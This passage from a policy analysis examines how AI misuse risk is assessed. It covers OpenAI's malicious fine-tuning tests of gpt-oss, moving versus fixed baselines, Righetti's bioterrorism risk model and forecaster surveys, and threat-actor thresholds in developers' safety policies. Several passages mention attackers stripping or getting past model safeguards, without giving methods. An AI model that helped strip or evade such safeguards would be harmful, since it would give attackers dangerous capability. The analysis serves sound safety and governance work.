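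| Four outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | Similar on average | About 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The fine-tuned model did better than human experts on some of the written questions but worse at finding errors in protocols, where the expert benchmark was 54%. In cybersecurity, extra training barely helped. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. The danger implied by a test score like this still depends on the actor. The researchers add that so many attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced team searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an intruder trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

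Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier. The results contributed to the decision to release it. According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field.

Two choices of comparison affect the result in opposite directions. The researchers did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so they underestimated what a determined attacker could already do with those, which makes gpt-oss look as if it adds more than it does. For the biology tests, they also used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests and was never available to the public. Wallace and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on what someone could get out of o3 by evading its safeguards, so comparing gpt-oss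 with it makes gpt-oss's contribution look smaller. By then OpenAI was also treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The comparison with o3 is therefore better evidence that gpt-oss was below the High threshold than that it added little to what people could already do.

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, and METR considers that OpenAI carried out five of the six urgent ones. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but did not disclose them. Outsiders can repeat the comparison with DeepSeek's model, since anyone can download both models, but they cannot check the judgment about High. METR was not asked to consider whether OpenAI should release the weights,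 or what an actor richer than the imagined one could do.

### Scrutiny scaled to the closed frontier

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) propose that the amount of checking an open release needs should depend on how it compares with the best closed models. They work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops the GLM models and has published the weights of some of them. A release that surpasses the best closed models needs the most intensive testing, a third-party audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. A release level with them needs standard tests and shared safety guidance. A release well below them needs only simplified tests and self-governance by developers and the open-source community.

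The reasoning is that an open model adds very little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. Tse and colleagues also want developers to simulate malicious modification, as OpenAI did, and to test again after any important change to the training data, the model's tools or the form of its release. They sort models into green, yellow and red zones by remaining risk. Developers can release a green model with open weights, but they must restrict or stage the release of a yellow one and suspend the release of a red one. Their example of a staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, which selected security partners evaluated before the company widened access and then published the weights.

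Tse and colleagues say that to set a threshold, assessors must also know which actors could realistically exploit a frontier open model. They describe four types, from ordinary users to teams with resources like a developer's, and think interactions between these types matter more than any single type. For example, if a capable team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, an ordinary user only has to download it.

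A closed model is an awkward baseline for an open one, even when both get the same test scores, because an open release gives attackers the same ability without a provider's filters and account bans. Kapoor and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that closed models are safe. Their warning seems justified, since a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past a model's safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. An open release therefore adds risk over a closed model of equal ability, though less than it would if the closed model's safeguards always worked. Tse and colleagues account for this by treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

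### Why measure the model

Marginal-risk assessors can work without a list of suspects, so they don't overlook people who become capable only because of a model. A tester who finds that a model would not help a novice has learned something about all novices, including those unknown to any agency.

Developers can also measure what a model adds before they release it. OpenAI had its results before anyone outside the company could download gpt-oss, whereas intelligence about what someone intends may arrive late or never. Once a model's weights are public, a bad result can no longer keep attackers from getting the model. Developers need no classified information to run such tests, and other researchers can repeat many of them.

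The best argument for the marginal view is that it counts only the risk the model itself adds. An open model can produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that the same information is on the internet. Without a baseline, an assessor might count everything a model has learned as a hazard. Restricting the model would then burden legitimate users while barely hindering attackers. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) justifies considering marginal risk on the grounds that it keeps restrictions in proportion to the danger.

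Even when a search engine and a model provide the same facts, a person may get further with the model because it can also answer follow-up questions. Most of the tests in the gpt-oss study measure what the model can do by itself, but only trials with people can show how much it helps a novice.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their steps don't include a way to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, so the steps alone can't determine whether to release it. The steps also cover only kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of.

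### When the baseline moves

AI developers do not share a baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some compare a new model with human performance and others with competitors' models, whereas most mature safety-critical industries judge systems against a stable baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the unsettled question of whether the baseline should be a world with or without current AI systems and, if with them, whether a company should count its own earlier models or only its competitors'.

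The choice matters most when there are many releases. Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each adds 10% to the risk that existed just before it. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation works with others.

| Release | Increase over the release before | Total risk (starting level = 1) | Amount this release adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.21 | 0.11 |
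| 5 | 10% | 1.61 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 10% | 2.14 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.59 | 0.24 |

Suppose each of ten successive releases raises the risk by 10% over the one before. A regulator who allowed any release that added less than 15% would approve all ten, leaving the risk at about 2.6 times its starting level. A regulator who capped the total risk at twice the starting level would stop the eighth.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* advises assessors to state increases in risk in absolute terms, and the last column shows one reason to do so. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, the tenth model adds more than twice as much risk as the first, although both raise it by the same percentage.

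Bengio and colleagues make the same point without numbers in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Small increases in risk from successive open releases can compound into a substantial increase in total risk, even if each release's marginal risk looks acceptable. Jide Alaga and Michael Chen, whose work *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites, call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which risk rises undetected across the whole field. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is blunter, saying that making each open-weight release depend on a comparison with the last one would be "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

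Measurement error makes this worse. Wallace and colleagues report that the uncertainty on some of their tests was several percentage points wide, so they could not always tell whether two models differed. An increase of 10% could easily go undetected. Ten developers in a row could each truthfully report that their model was not measurably more dangerous than the one before.

The problem can also arise with only two releases. If two companies are about to release equally capable models in the same week, each can say that its own release adds nothing because the other model will be out anyway. Each claim is correct when considered separately, but a week later the world has a capability it did not have before. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly warns that companies that take into account the models they expect from competitors may each behave recklessly because they expect the others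 to.

The moving baseline is useful for decisions about a single model. If attackers already have nine of the ten models, blocking the tenth prevents only what the tenth adds, and an official deciding about that model needs to know this. The figure misleads when people use it to judge the whole series. The example also assumes that nothing else changes. New models may overlap in what they offer an attacker, and defenders improve too, so the real total could grow by less than 10% with each model, or even fall. Finding out requires measuring the total, which can't be done by comparing a model only with the previous release.

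### How far open models lag

The usual baseline for an open model is the best closed model, so it matters how far open models lag behind. The lag has been shrinking. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy analysis, cites a 2024 estimate by the research organization Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the lag at less than one year on prominent benchmarks, though the caption of the accompanying chart, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score using Epoch's 2025 data, puts it at approximately one year. Developers have since released stronger models of both kinds, so the lag may have changed.

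Open models can lag closed ones in general ability but trail them by much less on a particular hazard. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of tacit knowledge in biology, and that after malicious fine-tuning it scored one point above o3. The best open and closed models were all within five points of the estimated score of human experts. The scores may be close partly because the test had become too easy to separate good models from better ones. But assessors who assumed that open models were a year behind on everything would have been wrong about this test.

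If the lag is about a year, a capability first available only through a company's service can be downloaded about a year later. This is a problem for Tse and colleagues' scale, because it compares models with the best closed models, which keep improving. A capability that calls for an outside audit this year could qualify for simplified tests in two years, although it would help an attacker just as much. Relaxing the checks makes sense only if defences have improved in the meantime. Tse and colleagues partly allow for this by setting red lines that do not depend on other models, and by considering society's ability to absorb harm when they set thresholds.

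### Fixing the baseline

The simplest remedy is to choose a reference date and compare every later model with the tools that existed then. In the example of ten releases, this would make the total increase of about 160% obvious by the last model. Many assessors already do something close to this when they compare a model with an internet search, though search engines also change.

The older a fixed baseline date gets, the less officials can learn about a new model from the comparison, because it also attributes to that model the effects of everything released in between. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* accepts that comparing a new model with other available ones can be useful, provided it isn't the only comparison. Developers could publish both figures with little extra effort, showing what the release changes and how much has changed since the fixed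 date.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the right threshold for release. This is sensible for a single company, but the ten models in the example might come from ten companies, and none would be responsible for the total. A government or a joint industry body could do the review better. It would also have to act before the total reached the limit. Tse and colleagues concede that if a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, only measures elsewhere in society can still help.

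Others want absolute limits alongside marginal ones. According to the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, companies or regulators must settle on a stable level of tolerable risk before they have something to compare marginal risk with. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, whose study relies heavily on comparisons, also caution that developers should consider absolute risk, since a series of open releases could otherwise push capabilities up to the High level or beyond without any single clear jump.

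An absolute limit on risk is hard to apply because it requires an estimate of the total, including how many people would try to cause harm. Assessors could postpone that question when they looked only at differences. In practice, most developers set a limit on capability instead. OpenAI's High threshold is one of these, but its definition still contains a comparison, because it refers to help beyond what novices would otherwise have. If that baseline includes open models already released, the limit rises whenever better ones come out. A developer could prevent this by writing a date for the baseline into the definition and publishing the test scores that count as crossing the limit. OpenAI has not published its criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether its limit has moved.

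## The view that risk should be estimated over the whole population of possible attackers

Suppose a trial finds that an AI model raises the share of novices who can complete a dangerous laboratory task from 1% to 11%. The increase in the likelihood of an attack depends on how many novices there are and how many of them would ever try, and neither the trial nor a list of weapons programs provides those numbers. On the population view, assessors have to estimate how many people are capable and how many of those would act, even though nobody can name these people.

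In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), of the non-profit research organisation GovAI, attempts this for one kind of attack. He estimates the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic, first with existing tools and then with hypothetical AI systems that help with the work. A lone attacker means one person or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, and an epidemic means more than 10,000 deaths within three years. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has the most room to change their chances. States and larger groups would need separate estimates, and he regards his result as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk.

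### Six numbers multiplied together

The model, which builds on earlier ones including Sandberg and Nelson's, has six parameters:

- A is the number of people who could afford the equipment.
- L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, with no police to worry about.
- O is the share of those who would also get past the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection. The rest fail or get caught.
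- R is the share who would try in a given year, which means spending at least a month on it.
- E is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic.
- D is the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups: people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else with enough money. He then combines them:

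Chance of an epidemic in a year = E × Σ (A × L × O × R)

Expected deaths in a year = D × chance of an epidemic in a year

R is intent expressed as a rate. An assessor estimates how often somebody in a large group would try, much as an actuary estimates how many drivers will crash without knowing which ones. These are the values for existing tools, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| | Biology doctorates | STEM bachelors | Everyone else |
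| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (A) | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
| Could do the laboratory work (L) | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Would get past the other obstacles (O) | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| Capable people | 22,000 (2,000–66,000) | 100,000 (4,000–310,000) | 49,000 (2,000–150,000) |
| Would try, per million per year (R) | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |

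The counts of people start from American graduation records. US universities award about 2,600 relevant biology doctorates a year. Righetti multiplies this by 16 to include earlier graduates whose skills are still current, by 0.6 for the share who could afford equipment costing $10,000 to $100,000, and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. The result is about 87,000 people, which he rounds to 100,000 and then raises to 150,000 after checking it against private sources.

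The laboratory rates are much less certain. Some of the specialists Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle with a virus outside their own field, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. Success also depends a lot on persistence. Righetti estimates that of the people willing to spend one month on such a project, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. He also used the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, in which the median respondent gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. On those figures, people who keep going for at least six months account for 85% of the successes. To raise the overall rate by much, an AI model would have to speed up the work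 for people who give up after three to six months.

For the obstacles outside the laboratory, he looked partly at past plots. One database records 48 attempts by individuals to obtain biological agents, of which 10 succeeded. He used a slightly higher success rate for the two less-trained groups, because anyone who has managed the laboratory work is probably more capable than the average plotter.

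At 0.3 attempts per million people per year, the 22,000 capable biologists would carry out 0.0066 attacks a year, or about one every 150 years. The capable STEM graduates add 0.003 and everyone else about 0.0005, which makes the annual chance of an attack roughly 1% (0.1–8%). Righetti gives an attack about a 20% chance of causing an epidemic. This is the rounded product (16%) of a 40% chance that any known design could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker chooses it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The annual probability of an epidemic is therefore 0.15%. Based on the record of natural epidemics, he assumes 2.5 million deaths, with an interval from 100,000 to 10 million.

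These figures come from the chapter where Righetti derives each parameter. The printed values are rounded and some are medians, so they don't exactly reproduce his totals. For example, the three groups of capable people add up to 171,000, while his total is 89,000. The summary tables describe O as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the chapter treats it as the share who succeed. The rate for STEM graduates also appears as 26%, 33% and 50% in different places. A twofold error is small compared with the model's other uncertainties, but the chapter is the better starting point for repeating the calculation.

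### Eleven times as many capable people, seven times the risk

Two hypothetical test results define the main AI scenario. In one, a randomised trial finds that AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of STEM graduates who can produce an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. In the other, AI helps STEM graduates write attack plans that judges score at 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study.

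Righetti then raises the laboratory success rate from 1% to 11% for STEM graduates, from 20% to 40% for biologists, and to 1% for everyone else. The scenario also includes help with planning, but the newly capable would be less talented on average than the few who were capable before, so he assumes the two effects roughly cancel and leaves O unchanged. He also doubles the intent rate for the two less-trained groups, since more people might try if they expected to succeed. In a second scenario, AI or another technology also helps find more dangerous viruses, which raises E to 30% and D to 10 million. Both scenarios leave out any safeguards that developers or governments might add.

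| | Existing tools | AI helps with laboratory work and planning | AI also helps find viruses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capable people | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) | 981,000 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17–14.63%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 52,000 (4,000–985,000) |

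In the main scenario, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Multiplying the central values by hand shows why. This gives slightly different totals from the simulation, but similar proportions.

| | Capable people, existing tools | Attacks per 1,000 years | Capable people, with AI | Attacks per 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
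| Biology doctorates | 19,500 | 5.9 | 39,000 | 11.7 |
| STEM bachelors | 52,000 | 1.6 | 572,000 | 34.3 |
| Everyone else | 26,000 | 0.3 | 520,000 | 10.4 |
| Total | 97,500 | 7.7 | 1,131,000 | 56.4 |

Without AI, biologists are a fifth of the capable people but account for three quarters of the expected attacks. With AI, they are only about 3%, because nearly all the newly capable people come from other groups, which Righetti assumes are less likely to try. The average intent rate among capable people therefore falls from about 0.08 to 0.05 per million per year, even though he doubles the rate for most of them. Reporting only the growth in capable people would overstate the growth in risk.

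The sevenfold figure also depends on that doubling. If intent had stayed the same, the probability of an attack would have risen about 4.4 times. So a good part of the increase comes from an assumption about motivation, which a laboratory trial can't test. If all three groups were instead equally likely to try, the risk would rise as fast as the number of capable people.

In the second scenario, the number of capable people stays the same and the probability rises only slightly, but expected deaths nearly quadruple because the epidemics are worse. An assessor who counted only capable people would miss this increase.

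### What expected deaths measure

The expected 14,000 deaths a year is an average over many years. In about 99 years out of 100, no lone attacker would cause an epidemic, and in the remaining year the deaths could run into the millions. Expected harm is useful because it puts very different dangers into one unit. An assessor could add separate estimates for states or larger terrorist groups to the total for lone attackers, and a developer can compare the total with the cost of a safeguard. Righetti converts the 12,000 additional deaths into about $100 billion a year, using a US government figure of roughly $8.75 million per life.

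Under this unit, a 1% chance of a million deaths counts as no worse than 10,000 certain deaths. Many governments would consider it worse, since a single disaster that killed a million people could overwhelm hospitals and disrupt a whole economy. The distinction also affects Righetti's argument that the AI scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That definition seems to describe harm that has happened, but his figure is an average that includes many years without any. An epidemic caused by an attacker would easily meet the definition, but it is harder to decide how small a chance of one should count.

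His estimate of expected deaths may also be too low on his own assumptions. The 2,000 is the median of his simulations, but expected harm is an average, and a few simulations with very high death tolls pull the average well above the median. If the results are roughly lognormal, a skewed distribution he assumes for many of his inputs, the average would be about four times the median. The expected toll would then be about 8,000 deaths a year with existing tools and, if the 14,000 is also a median, nearly 60,000 in the main AI scenario.

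Righetti considers the present risk much smaller than other public health priorities. He thinks the AI scenarios would justify specific safeguards, such as filters on a model's answers, but not measures that would deprive science and medicine of most of AI's benefits. A reader who used the averages would probably want stronger safeguards.

### Choosing the intent rates

No one can count the people who would cause an epidemic if they were able to. Righetti instead compares this with rarer and commoner kinds of violence and with survey answers, and settles on a rate by judgment:

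| Basis | Attempts per million people per year | How he treats it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STEM graduates who pursued biological agents, 1993–2024 | About 0.01 | Roughly comparable |
| Plots to assassinate US presidents | About 0.1 | Roughly comparable |
| People with extreme beliefs, multiplied by the share who act on such beliefs | 0.00002–0.01 | Too low |
| Survey answers about STEM graduates | 0.01–100 | Too high |
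| Survey answers about biologists | 1–100 | Too high |
| His rate for STEM graduates | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | |
| His rate for biologists | 0.3 (0.03–3) | |

The first row comes from a database of 13 recorded cases, in which about half of the people whose education is known had at least a bachelor's degree. Dividing that share of the cases among some 21 million STEM graduates over 30 years gives about one case per 100 million people per year. The belief-based estimate starts from a guess that 450,000 people in the United States hold views that could justify an epidemic, such as a hatred of humanity. Righetti thinks this estimate is too low because it leaves out people who act without any ideology.

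The assassination figure looks like a mistake. The main text gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years (one person-year is one person living for one year), while the appendix gives one plot per 400 million. The appendix is right, because there were 32 plots after the Second World War in a country that Righetti assumes had about 175 million adults on average. That puts the rate at about 0.0025 per million person-years, 40 times lower than in the main text and just below the bottom of his range for STEM graduates. Correcting it would be a reason to lower his central estimate.

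There are also reasons to raise the estimate. Police may stop plots without publicising them, and people abandon plots that nobody else hears of. About eight incidents involving the poison ricin have become public in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti they believed more than ten people a year intend to use it. Attacks with a particular motive also come in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, so an average over 30 quiet years could be a poor guide to the next five.

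Righetti's decision to give biologists ten times the rate of STEM graduates matters more than either correction, because it is the main reason that risk grows more slowly than the number of capable people. He argues that biologists are more aware that such an attack is possible and more likely to expect success. The best-known example is Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher suspected of sending the 2001 letters. His argument is plausible, but one suspect can't establish a factor of ten. The survey respondents rated biologists as more dangerous by an even larger margin. Their median answer implied about 10 attempts per million biologists per year, or roughly one attack every five years from biologists alone. Nobody is known to have deliberately caused an epidemic this way, so Righetti seems right to have used a much lower rate.

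The model also assumes that people who want to attack are as capable as others in their group. Research on lone terrorists suggests that many are incompetent and make mistakes that get them caught, so the model may overstate the risk. But people who know they could succeed may be more willing to try, which would make the model understate the risk. Righetti leaves this link between ability and intent to future work.

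His intervals are wide mostly because of uncertainty about biologists' intent and about the largest epidemics. The intent rate for biologists could be ten times higher or lower than his central value, which would greatly change the baseline risk because biologists account for most of the expected attacks. The number of biologists is less uncertain and is known to within a factor of about three or four.

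For STEM graduates, ability and intent must both rise to produce a very large effect. Righetti finds that expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only their laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their intent rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. If AI makes an attack easier and publicity about AI makes it more appealing, a test that measures only how much easier the attack becomes could miss most of the danger.

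### Review and independent forecasts

Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model in March and April 2025. The specialists included Kathleen Vogel, whose work on tacit knowledge supports the case for studying organisations. Reviewers read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, gave a range for each parameter, and then made overall estimates, which could differ from the model's.

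Their medians were close to his, though lower for the AI scenario. Across all 11, the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% (0.01–1%) with existing tools to 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) with AI help, and the number of expected deaths rose from 2,000 (100–68,000) to 8,000 (550–250,000). The specialists, taken separately, thought AI would raise the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000 and the probability from 0.2% to 0.6%. They too expected the number of capable people to grow faster than the risk.

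The reviewers disagreed much more than the medians suggest. In several cases, two reviewers' 90% ranges for the same parameter didn't overlap, so at least one range must have excluded the true value. The reviewers had also seen Righetti's estimates before giving their own, which probably drew their answers towards his. He acknowledges this trade-off between informing people and anchoring them. The review is good evidence that specialists found his numbers reasonable, but weaker evidence that they would have reached the same numbers on their own.

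The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study made their forecasts without seeing his numbers. They were 46 experts in biology or biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The question was how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028, and how the answer would change under 13 scenarios for AI capability. The median expert gave these annual probabilities:

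| Condition | Median expert's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening by suppliers of synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The generalists' results were similar. The panel's baseline is twice Righetti's 0.15%, although its question set a minimum death toll ten times higher. Both numbers can be right, because the panel's question wasn't restricted to lone attackers. The studies also overlap, because Righetti used the panel's answers as one of his sources and recruited his five superforecasters from its participants.

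Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then tested OpenAI's o3 with SecureBio and found that it already matched them in April 2025. Taken at face value, the panel's conditional forecast meant that the risk was now 1.5%.

Later forecasters didn't accept that conclusion. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and specialists in biosecurity or virology for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents' median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this survey explicitly counted accidents. They may have decided that a good score on a written test is weaker evidence of real laboratory help than the first panel had supposed.

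The survey accompanied a trial that supported this doubt. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic laboratory tasks. Of those with access to AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% finished all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could be due to chance. The median forecaster had predicted 27% and 12% respectively. After Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results, 65 answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate among the 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

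The trial comes closest to measuring the change in L that Righetti's scenario requires, and it found no sign of one. But it used easier tasks than his scenario does, and models that are now more than a year old, so it doesn't rule out such a change with current models. Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the risk if a repeat trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Forecasters expected a fivefold increase in the success rate to only slightly more than double the risk, which is a weaker link between ability and harm than Righetti assumes.

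### Whether guesses about rare events are worth making

Critics of such estimates object that the important numbers are guesses, much as critics of earlier US bioterrorism risk models did. The record of attacks is too short to distinguish an event that happens once in a hundred years from one that happens once in a thousand. The chance of 20 years without an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 97% under Righetti's baseline and 81% under the AI scenario, so two decades without one would be very weak evidence for either estimate over the other. Experts using similar models can also reach very different answers, and Righetti mentions such a dispute between Matthew Bunn and John Mueller over nuclear terrorism.

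There is little agreement among forecasters to rely on. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk of a large outbreak at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least a 200-fold difference. The forecasters who best predicted the trial's results also disagreed widely, with a median estimate of 0.18%.

Righetti accepts that some of the uncertainty may never go away, but replies that explicit guesses let people see which assumptions they disagree about. Two specialists arguing over whether AI bioterrorism is a serious threat might find that they agree on how many people could do the laboratory work but differ a hundredfold on how many would try. They would then know that another laboratory trial won't settle their argument. He has published the model as an online calculator so that readers can enter their own values.

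This is a good defence of writing the numbers down, partly because companies have to guess anyway. A company deciding whether to withhold a model that might help novices must assume something about whether enough of them would misuse it. But the defence doesn't make the totals reliable, and it is easy to repeat a figure such as 14,000 deaths a year without its interval of 1,200 to 305,000.

The comparison between scenarios is more reliable than the totals. If Righetti has overestimated everyone's intent by a factor of ten, the annual probability is ten times too high both with and without AI, and AI still multiplies it by about seven. Errors in E also cancel, as do errors in D when comparing expected deaths, as long as AI doesn't change those parameters. The ratio depends mostly on how much AI improves each group's abilities, which trials can measure, and on how the groups' intent rates compare.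 An assessor can therefore have some confidence that a particular capability would multiply the risk several times, even with very little idea whether the result is one epidemic in a hundred years or one in a thousand.

Deciding how much to spend on safeguards also requires knowing the total. Righetti expects the intent rate to be harder to estimate than the other parameters, but thinks government agencies may be able to do better than he could because they have private information. Police and intelligence files on abandoned and foiled plots would be an obvious place to start, although agencies opened them to follow particular suspects rather than to estimate a rate.

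## Developers' compromise: thresholds set by class of actor

AI developers have to decide whether to release a model without knowing how many people would misuse it. The leading companies mostly handle this by describing a type of person, such as a novice with a science degree, and deciding in advance how much help a model may give that person before the company must add safeguards. This type of person has the role that a named country has in an intelligence estimate. The companies publish their thresholds in frontier safety policies, which became an industry norm after a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

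### Who the policies describe

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, James Zhang copied out the descriptions of threat actors in twelve developers' safety policies as of 21 April 2026. The wording below for Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft comes from his survey. Anthropic has since revised its policy, so its entries follow the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach a year later.

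| Company | Actors in chemical and biological risk | Actors in cyber risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate STEM degree; for novel weapons, a well-resourced team | No cyber threshold |
| OpenAI | Novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background; also experts | Professional hackers, though the High threshold describes only the work |
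| Google DeepMind | Low to medium resourced actors | Well-resourced state actors |
| Meta | Low and moderate skill actors, including small cells; also well-resourced groups of high-skilled actors | Human expert teams, as a measure of effort |
| Microsoft | Medium-skilled actors, such as people with a STEM education; also experts with a doctorate | Low-skilled actors up to well-resourced experts |

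None of these descriptions names a country.

Anthropic and OpenAI both define their lower biological thresholds by how much a model helps people with limited expertise. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Because OpenAI fixed the baseline at 2021, newer open models don't raise it.

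A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. This is easier to test than a threshold based on a class of actor, since testers only have to check whether the model can do the work, but it doesn't tell readers who might use the model. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached the higher Critical threshold. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at that level.

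Crossing a threshold commits the company to safeguards. The Decoder reports that OpenAI must secure a model that reaches the High level before deploying it. Anthropic promises at least what it calls ASL-3 protections for a model that reaches either of its chemical and biological thresholds. These include automatic filters on users' requests and the model's answers, vetting of customers who need the filters lifted, payments to people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic has committed to this whatever its competitors do, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

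### How states return at the upper thresholds

Anthropic's upper biological threshold used to mention states. In March 2025, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, refers instead to moderately resourced threat actors, including teams with expert backing. The current policy, revised in May, refers to "a well-resourced team". Anthropic's example is a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programs.

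Anthropic also changed how much help and how much damage would count. In February it was concerned with novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The current threshold includes weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19, which makes it easier to reach. But a model must now replace scarce expertise. It must enable a team to complete the whole process from design to use, when the same team with only the AI models of 2023 would have needed to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. This is probably harder to meet than a requirement of substantial help. Because the definitions changed, a difference between Anthropic's findings from before and after May does not necessarily mean that its models have become more or less dangerous.

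Anthropic still relies on intelligence about specific countries for part of its reasoning. As evidence that secret weapons programs exist, it cites the US State Department's 2025 report on compliance with arms control treaties, in which the department assesses countries by name. Defining a threshold by class of actor can hide this reliance, because "a well-resourced team" sounds like an assumption about people in general when it partly reflects what governments believe about particular states.

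Anthropic's promised protections are better suited to stopping novices than state programs. The company believes its ASL-3 security would make it difficult for most attackers to steal its models' weights, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. At the upper threshold, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover more kinds of use. It recommends that the whole industry adopt stronger safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get around reliably, but says it cannot commit to this alone. Anthropic mentions "top-tier states" only under a separate threshold, for AI that could automate research in fields such as weapons development and AI itself.

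### Zhang's survey and a complete profile

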